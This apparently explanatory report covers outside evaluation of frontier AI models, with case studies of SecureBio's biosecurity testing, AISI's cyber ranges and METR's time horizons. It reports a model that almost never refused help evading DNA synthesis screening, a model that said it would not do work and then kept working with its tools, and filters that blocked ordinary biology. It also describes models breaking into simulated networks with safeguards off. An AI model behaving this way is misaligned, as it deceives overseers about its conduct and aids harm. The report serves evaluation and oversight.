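# Independent evaluation of frontier language models and how its findings reach developers

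## What outside evaluation is and how findings reach developers

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do agents, which carry out longer jobs such as writing software. The companies that train and release these models, called developers, test them before release. Outside evaluation is testing by people the developer does not employ, including nonprofits, specialist firms, government institutes, academics, journalists and sometimes a single researcher with an ordinary account. Most of it concerns "frontier" models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

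Developers know their own models best, but they also have a conflict of interest in judging them. The company that must decide whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it before a competitor does, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Outsiders may also have knowledge that AI engineers lack, for example about viruses or how criminals break into networks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also uses outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the material would help attackers or competitors, so the company lets evaluators read it and publish their conclusions. Outside tests still cannot certify that a model is safe, because the science is too young, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*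 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### From training data to release

To train a model, the developer runs it over a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In a second stage, called fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations and then on rewards. People or other models score its answers, and training shifts the weights toward answers that score well. Part of this stage teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer also builds a product around the model, with standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as web search, and filters, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. The developer then decides whether to release the model,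 to whom, and with which safeguards, usually after work on the next model has begun.

A finding can lead to changes at any of these points, but some are harder to change than others. A filter sits outside the model, so the developer can change it without retraining. New rewards or better refusal training require another round of fine-tuning and another check that nothing else broke. Training data is the hardest to change. A developer can remove texts on a dangerous subject, but in practice this tends to benefit the next model rather than the one under test. In principle, the company can always delay, restrict or cancel the release.

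Outside evaluators often join this sequence late, typically receiving a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) shortly before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A fault found that late is more likely to lead to a changed filter or a warning in the release documents than to different training data. But if evaluators start earlier, the model may change so much before launch that the public gets a substantially different version from the one they tested.

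### Who does the testing, and how

In-house evaluation is the developer's own testing. In January 2024 it still made up most evaluation of proprietary models, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position, on behalf of several large developers, that outside assessments complement rather than replace this internal work.

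In contracted evaluation, outsiders assess a model under an agreement with its developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms. Outside organisations run tests of their own design on early checkpoints. Reviewers examine the company's methods and evidence without repeating the experiments, which makes sense when those need more computing power than an outsider has. Specialists, such as biologists, try the model on problems from their own field and score how much it helped. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

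Contracted evaluators are not always paid. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, but some decline it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Government institutes also count as contracted evaluators when they test a model before release, because they do so by agreement with its developer.

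Fully independent evaluation needs no agreement with the developer. The evaluator opens an account, or downloads the model if the developer has published the weights, and starts testing. METR does some of this too. Its public list of model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 has fifteen reports, twelve labelled "Partnership" and three labelled "No company involvement". Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and have weights anyone can download.

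Most independent evaluators have only the access an ordinary user has. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that only a few had early or privileged access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets more access. Researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. They may also have trouble finding someone to report flaws to. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a coordination centre that would pass standard flaw reports to the companies they concern.

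Evaluators rely on a few main kinds of test, and AISI uses most of them. Automated question sets cost little to run, and a program can grade them in bulk. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden inside a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to make the system fail. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Of these tests, uplift studies most directly address the main question about misuse, which is whether the model makes a person more able to do harm. AISI can run automated tests within days, while full red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, so it starts with the quick tests and moves on to the slower ones when a result looks worrying.

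Tests also differ in what they measure. Some measure capability (what a model can do at its best), some measure propensity (what it tends to do, such as deceive its user), and others measure how well its safeguards hold. Capability tests are especially sensitive to elicitation, the tools, prompts and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. A low score can therefore result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model, and AISI concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to come close to measuring a model's full capability.

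### How much evaluators can see

Casper and colleagues take their vocabulary for access from software security. With black-box access, evaluators can type inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole system, including its weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and retrain it. Casper and colleagues add their own category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, data and internal test results that show how the developer built and deployed the model.

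Black-box testing is like judging software without reading or modifying its source code. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they can prove that a fault exists by producing it, but they are much less able to show that a fault is absent. Black-box testing also makes it hard to locate a fault. An evaluator who sees only a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter, which a developer needs to know to fix a problem. With white-box access, evaluators can calculate promising attacks instead of guessing at them, and can fine-tune the model to see whether it has a harmful ability that its trained refusals conceal.

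Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as requiring white-box access or a close equivalent. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve "white-box" for deeper control over how training changes the weights. Two evaluators who both report "grey-box access" may therefore have had different kinds of access.

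Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator needs into three elements: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, a version without training against harmful answers, filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal test results, description of the safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
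| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed internal test methods, settings for tools and for running the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, full control over fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

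They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a larger jump or when the release decision depends on the result. They intend the levels to match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. They acknowledge that other readings of the code are possible.

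Even AL1, the table's minimum on this reading, allows evaluators four working weeks, compared with the week or so they had with the two Claude models. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights the developer kept private. Developers have reason to be cautious. For example, word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and leaked details of a filter's weak spots would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues still think developers can provide AL2, because existing technical and legal protections can contain most of the risk.

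### Six routes for a finding

Once evaluators have found something, the finding can reach the developer in six ways.

1. In a private report before release, evaluators send their results to the developer while it can still alter the model or its safeguards.
2. In a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model, a passage sums up what the outsiders tested and found.
3. Through a published study or press story, researchers or journalists put the finding before the public and the developer at about the same time.
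4. In an incident investigation, outsiders examine records and question staff after something has gone wrong.
5. Through a public benchmark, a standard set of tasks or a ranking, developers see how their models compare and may train the next one to do better.
6. Under a legal duty, a developer must let outsiders examine its models or practices whether or not it would have invited them.

One finding may well take several of these routes, and its wording can change on the way. METR (2026) reports that it drafted a summary of its evaluation for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text, which is the only version that readers of the card see.

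### How the practice developed

System cards developed from an earlier idea, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every trained model should come with a short document stating its intended uses and its measured performance under different conditions, including for different groups of people. The paper's two examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. A model card is a form of disclosure, and the proposal does not require anyone outside the company to do the measuring.

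Outside testers became visible with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks about forty adversarial testers by name and says their work informed the company's risk assessments and the system card. It also says that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans or policies. The first entry on METR's list, an evaluation of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dates from the same month.

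Governments then set up their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed in February 2025. An American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed to cooperate with it, and the two started to organise joint tests. Outside evaluators' access to models grew more slowly than the institutions did. In early 2024, as far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information, the evaluators developers invited had black-box access and limited documentation.

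In 2026 a closer arrangement appeared, in which an embedded evaluator has access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR piloted this at Anthropic in March. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use it more widely. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, on terms that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers weaker than the promise. Most of this remains voluntary, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies. An Illinois law makes annual outside audits compulsory for large developers, but that requirement takes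 effect only in 2028.

### Tracing a change back to a finding

Suppose an evaluator reports a weakness in March and the developer fixes it in April. The report may have caused the fix, but the developer's own testers may have found the weakness in February, or the fix may have been part of an update that was already scheduled. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. They can just as easily miss an evaluator's influence, because the developer may quietly fix a fault before release and the evaluator who found it may have signed an agreement not to discuss it.

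Published documents can give an incomplete account of outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often without describing their methods and sometimes without naming them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The public knows about these redactions because METR had secured the right to disclose that they were made.

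A claim that outside evaluation influenced developers can also be true but hard to assess. Brundage and colleagues write that testing by the British and American institutes identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. A reader would want to know what the issues were, how developers addressed them, and whose account this is based on.

OpenAI left a better record for gpt-oss, models whose weights it published for anyone to download. It had fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user might achieve, and it asked outside assessors to criticise the method. Although the assessors changed only the test and not the model, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest.

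To show that outside evaluation made a difference, one must establish what the evaluators found, what the developer changed, and who says the finding caused the change. The best evidence of cause is usually a specific change that the developer publicly attributes to the finding, though this evidence is imperfect because companies like to look responsive. An evaluator's account is also evidence, with a similar weakness, since evaluators like to show that their work matters. If only the dates fit, the causal link is a conjecture. If no change is visible, the developer may have ignored the finding or addressed it without telling anyone.

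## SecureBio finds a missing safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra before release

In autumn 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for their usefulness in biological attacks, found that an unreleased OpenAI model almost never refused a type of harmful request that its recent predecessors had always refused. A week after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates, which establish the order of events, though some of the causes are unclear.

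OpenAI gave SecureBio access on Monday 26 October, and SecureBio sent preliminary findings that Friday, 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI sent updated candidate launch configurations. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on Tuesday 17 November. The early warning gave OpenAI 18 days before launch to address the problem. If SecureBio had waited until its final report to raise it, OpenAI would have had one full working day.

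### One checkpoint, several sets of safeguards

A dangerous biology request to an OpenAI model can be stopped by the model's trained refusals or by system-level filters, which SecureBio calls classifiers. A refusal alone doesn't show which of them was responsible.

SecureBio got around this by testing the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards switched on. Versions with full production safeguards showed what customers would meet. A version with the biological classifiers off showed how much the model's own training would hold back. A "railfree" version, with neither classifiers nor trained refusals for biology, showed what the model could do if nothing stopped it. (AISI also had safeguards disabled when it measured the same model's hacking skill, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).)

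This comparison needs no access to the model's weights or activations, but the developer must be willing to share versions that ordinary customers cannot get.

### What the model could do

On most measures, GPT-6.2 Astra was about as capable in biology as the model before it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many about why an experiment failed. The first version with classifiers off scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, against a human expert baseline of 21.6%. It also scored about 61% on a revised test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. SecureBio had measured 52% for GPT-5.5 in April.

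On the other question sets, Astra improved modestly on human pathogens but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and on a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have.

These scores leave out any question the model refused, which can make a cautious model look better than it would if it answered everything. In the GPT-5.5 comparison, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the human pathogen questions and still outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. Astra's scores measure its ability when it answers, so they don't measure how much help the public can get from it.

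SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks. In one, an agent had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. The railfree version's copies achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so some worked better than the originals.

OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes slightly lower scores on one group of biological tests and a small net gain on the more demanding group. OpenAI rated the model "High" for biological and chemical capability, the level below "Critical". It also asked two outside experts in pandemic science to use minimal, open-ended prompts to try to get ideas for new threats from a railfree version. They judged the model weak at this, according to a passage quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

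### The missing refusals

DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion benchmark measures whether an AI agent can help someone get past this screening. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of a railfree GPT-6 Astra. The model could clearly do much of the task, so it mattered whether safeguards would stop it.

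| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Removed | Off | 0% |
| Initial version, classifiers off | Present | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, classifiers off | Present | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | Present | On | 100% |

The initial version refused barely more often than the railfree one, so its refusal training had almost no effect on this task, and the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. An evaluator with access only to the production configurations would have seen 100% refusals throughout and had no reason to report a problem.

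The 2.1% figure needs careful interpretation because a model that doesn't refuse may still withhold dangerous material. In some cases, Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that a user could still apply the help to a harmful sequence.

SecureBio calls the behaviour a departure from earlier pre-release checkpoints, which had refused every request on this benchmark without help from classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* supports this for that model, whose launch candidate refused the task outright with the system filters off. But earlier, in April, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused only 23% of attempts at an older, related task. The two tests differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but Astra was probably not the first OpenAI checkpoint with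 inconsistent refusals in this area.

### What risk the fix removed

The fix probably changed very little for someone typing such a request into the public product, because the production classifiers blocked every request on the benchmark both before and after the update. The new refusals matter when the classifiers don't stop a request. SecureBio says this could happen if a user jailbreaks them, meaning finds a wording or trick that gets past them, or if OpenAI switches them off for customers it trusts.

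Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred such requests gets past the classifiers. The initial model would have refused about 2% of those, and the updated model would have refused all of them if it behaved as it did on the benchmark. That is a big assumption, because a trick that gets a request past the classifiers may also work on the model, in which case the two safeguards together would give less protection than their separate scores suggest. In their conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's experts could sometimes weaken its refusals by framing a request as benign.

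Developers keep adjusting their filters after release, which is another reason to want refusals in the model itself. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 hazardous and harmless biology prompts. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. The share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% within a week, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced both shifts to the system-level filters.

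The Claude change looks like an improvement, since a filter that blocks ordinary biology hinders researchers and students. But these results also show that a filter's performance at launch may not last. If a developer later loosens a filter too far, trained refusals could catch some of what it lets through. However, researchers with trusted access and no classifiers would still encounter those refusals, even when their work is legitimate.

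### Whether the fix reaches beyond the test

The updated version's 100% result comes from the same benchmark that exposed the fault. A developer could in principle get that result by training the model on the test questions, which would teach it little beyond recognising the test.

To guard against this, SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations, keeps some tasks entirely private, and regularly compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the rest. It also reports overall statistics so that developers cannot pick out individual tasks and optimise for them. These rules make simple memorisation less likely. They still allow a developer to write its own examples of the kind of request the model failed on, as they should, because that is a sensible way to repair a model. But such a repair might work well on close variants and not improve how the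 model handles related kinds of request.

The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the screening task outright, but after the model's limited release in June, SecureBio found that it refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. A perfect score on one class of request is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles biology requests in general.

Counting refusals also doesn't show how much help a model gives. SecureBio found that when GPT-5.5 refused the older screening task, it still typically submitted a partly correct answer. On other tasks, it sometimes said it wouldn't do the work and then continued working with its tools. To know whether a repaired model has stopped helping, someone has to check what it produces after it refuses.

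### Whether SecureBio's report caused the change

The timing and nature of the change suggest that OpenAI made it in response to SecureBio's findings. SecureBio reported a specific behaviour, and the next version OpenAI supplied differed in exactly that behaviour. SecureBio says the update followed its interim report, but does not explicitly say that the report caused the change.

However, the faulty version was an early one, and OpenAI may have found the problem itself or already planned a fix. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release. Mowshowitz quotes highlights from it, including an adjustment to the model's "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests". OpenAI says it made the adjustment because resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

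The highlight may describe the same repair. But it also covers GPT-6.2 Sol, a second model released alongside Astra, and it concerns resistance to jailbreaks, whereas SecureBio found that Astra rarely refused at all once the classifiers were off. OpenAI may have been fixing two related problems at once. SecureBio's report probably prompted the change to the screening refusals, or at least made it more urgent, but the account connecting the two comes from SecureBio itself.

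### How much time evaluators get

SecureBio had 19 days, counting the day it received access and the day it delivered its final report. This is long by recent standards. For earlier models, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives the following figures, compiled from public statements with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
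|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some describe how long the evaluator had access and others how long the work took. Many developers publish no figure, so the table may not be typical of the industry. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

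Even SecureBio's three weeks with Astra, which included 15 weekdays, were less than is usually recommended. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an outside-assessment standard that SecureBio helped write, says that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least that long.

A short testing window mostly limits evaluators to tests they have already built. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop. Uplift studies rarely fit into a short window either. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand jailbreaking, and said it was therefore unsure how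 well they would work against a highly motivated user.

Short access periods also leave little time to check a fix. SecureBio reported the missing refusals on the fifth day of its work with Astra, and the updated configurations arrived on the twelfth. If it had been given only eight days, as it was for GPT-5.5, it could still have found the fault, but its access would have ended before the updated configurations arrived.

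## Outside measurements of hacking skill and task length

SecureBio's main finding about GPT-6.2 Astra concerned a safeguard. Other outside tests measure what a model could do without safeguards, which matters because developers' policies require stronger protections as models become more capable. Two such measurements attracted attention in late 2026. AISI tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network, and METR updated its estimate of the longest tasks models can complete, measured by the hours a person would need to do them.

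### A network built to resist attack

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. The model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover when one fails, all without human help. In an earlier range called The Last Ones, AISI built a 32-step attack route through a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower is a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

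The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices, and experts reviewed the design's security. The builders planted no route through the network, so a model had to find one they hadn't intended.

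Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | about $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some press coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but the building time doesn't show how long human attackers would need to complete it.

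AISI also reported that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before, where earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

### What twelve successes can show

A model that sometimes fails can still succeed in twelve runs out of twelve. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is p^12, so a model that fails one time in ten would do it about 28% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes success rates that would produce such a record less than 2.5% of the time. Solving p^12 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.735, so the results are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

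The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes gives about 72%, so the test can't show that the newer model is more reliable. The fall in cost is better evidence of improvement. The earlier results for Claude Mythos Preview are also uncertain because they come from so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the newer checkpoint may have been no better at The Last Ones than the older one. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is too large to be explained by luck. Even if Sol had twelve attempts and failed them all, its true rate under those conditions would probably be below about 26%.

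These intervals cover only random variation between runs. Every run attacked the same network, so more runs wouldn't show how the models would do on a different one.

The test conditions limit what the results show more than the statistics do. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding. The test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The two models performed very differently on AISI's unwatched network, so their similar evasion scores give some reason to doubt that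 the gap would be as large on a network with active defenders.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI considers that they effectively started like an attacker with a foothold in the network. In the next version, it plans to test starting outside and inside the network separately. The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to navigate.

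AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than they can show on one test range. That is reasonable for their underlying skill, but they could do worse against a defended company, because the test had no defenders.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. Both now succeed in every run, so the range can measure little about their successors beyond speed and cost. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem by using tasks of widely varying length to place models on a continuous scale.

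METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times recorded while checking that the task works.

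METR first uses a separate, smaller set of tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix avoidable failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in total, after which people review suspicious successes. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so evaluation can be slow even when the model finishes each task quickly.

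From these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (h/t)^k. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). Suppose that k is 1, an illustrative value at which doubling a task's length halves the odds. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have these chances:

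| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6.75 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 27 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 54 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, k. For the same 50% horizon, it would be 13.5 hours with k at 2 and about 2.7 hours with k at 0.6. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results at one end affect the fit at the other. If a model begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve can flatten, which may lower the model's estimated 80% horizon even though it has become no worse at short tasks.

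### What 27 hours means

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes.

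A model with a horizon of 27 hours is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people 27 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, and their chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human comparison is closest to a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

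Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on forecasts. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, still stood by a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which would bring models to a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the November rate, going from 27 hours to 167 would take about 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, so models would get there in September 2027. This assumes that the faster rate continues and that a month-long task can be defined well enough to measure. METR's author doubted the second assumption, because most projects of that length involve working with other people and METR's tasks don't.

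### Disputes about the time horizon

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The estimate's author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

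An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it could make the doubling time itself wrong. METR has few human completion times for its longest tasks, and such an error could arise if it recruited more skilled people for the harder ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The logistic curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's author agrees that a more flexible curve would be better. He says the original suite had too few tasks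 to fit many more parameters, and that METR wanted a method people could easily understand.

Critics have a stronger case about which tasks METR chooses. It mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, and a program must be able to grade them. Developers can train models on that kind of task, as they do with public benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. A METR author concedes that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons grew at similar exponential rates in other fields, but their lengths differed widely. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because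 the models were poor at interpreting images.

METR has also repeatedly run short of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. After an earlier update in January, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

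The largest gap is between METR's tidy tasks and ordinary work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

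Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the charts with company data on real research work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated to METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations came from a general index of AI capability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against overextending METR's results than against the measurements themselves. METR says that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand every task shorter than X to a model.

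This evidence suggests that the time horizon is a fairly good measure of how fast models are improving at self-contained technical work, but it is a poor guide to which jobs a model can take over. The objection about tidy tasks is weaker for hacking, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked.

### How budget and tools change a score

Both measurements depend on elicitation, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises outside evaluators on how to handle it. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges with a harness that condensed earlier work while preserving the important parts. A model that loses track of what it has already tried may fail a long task even if it can do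 each step.

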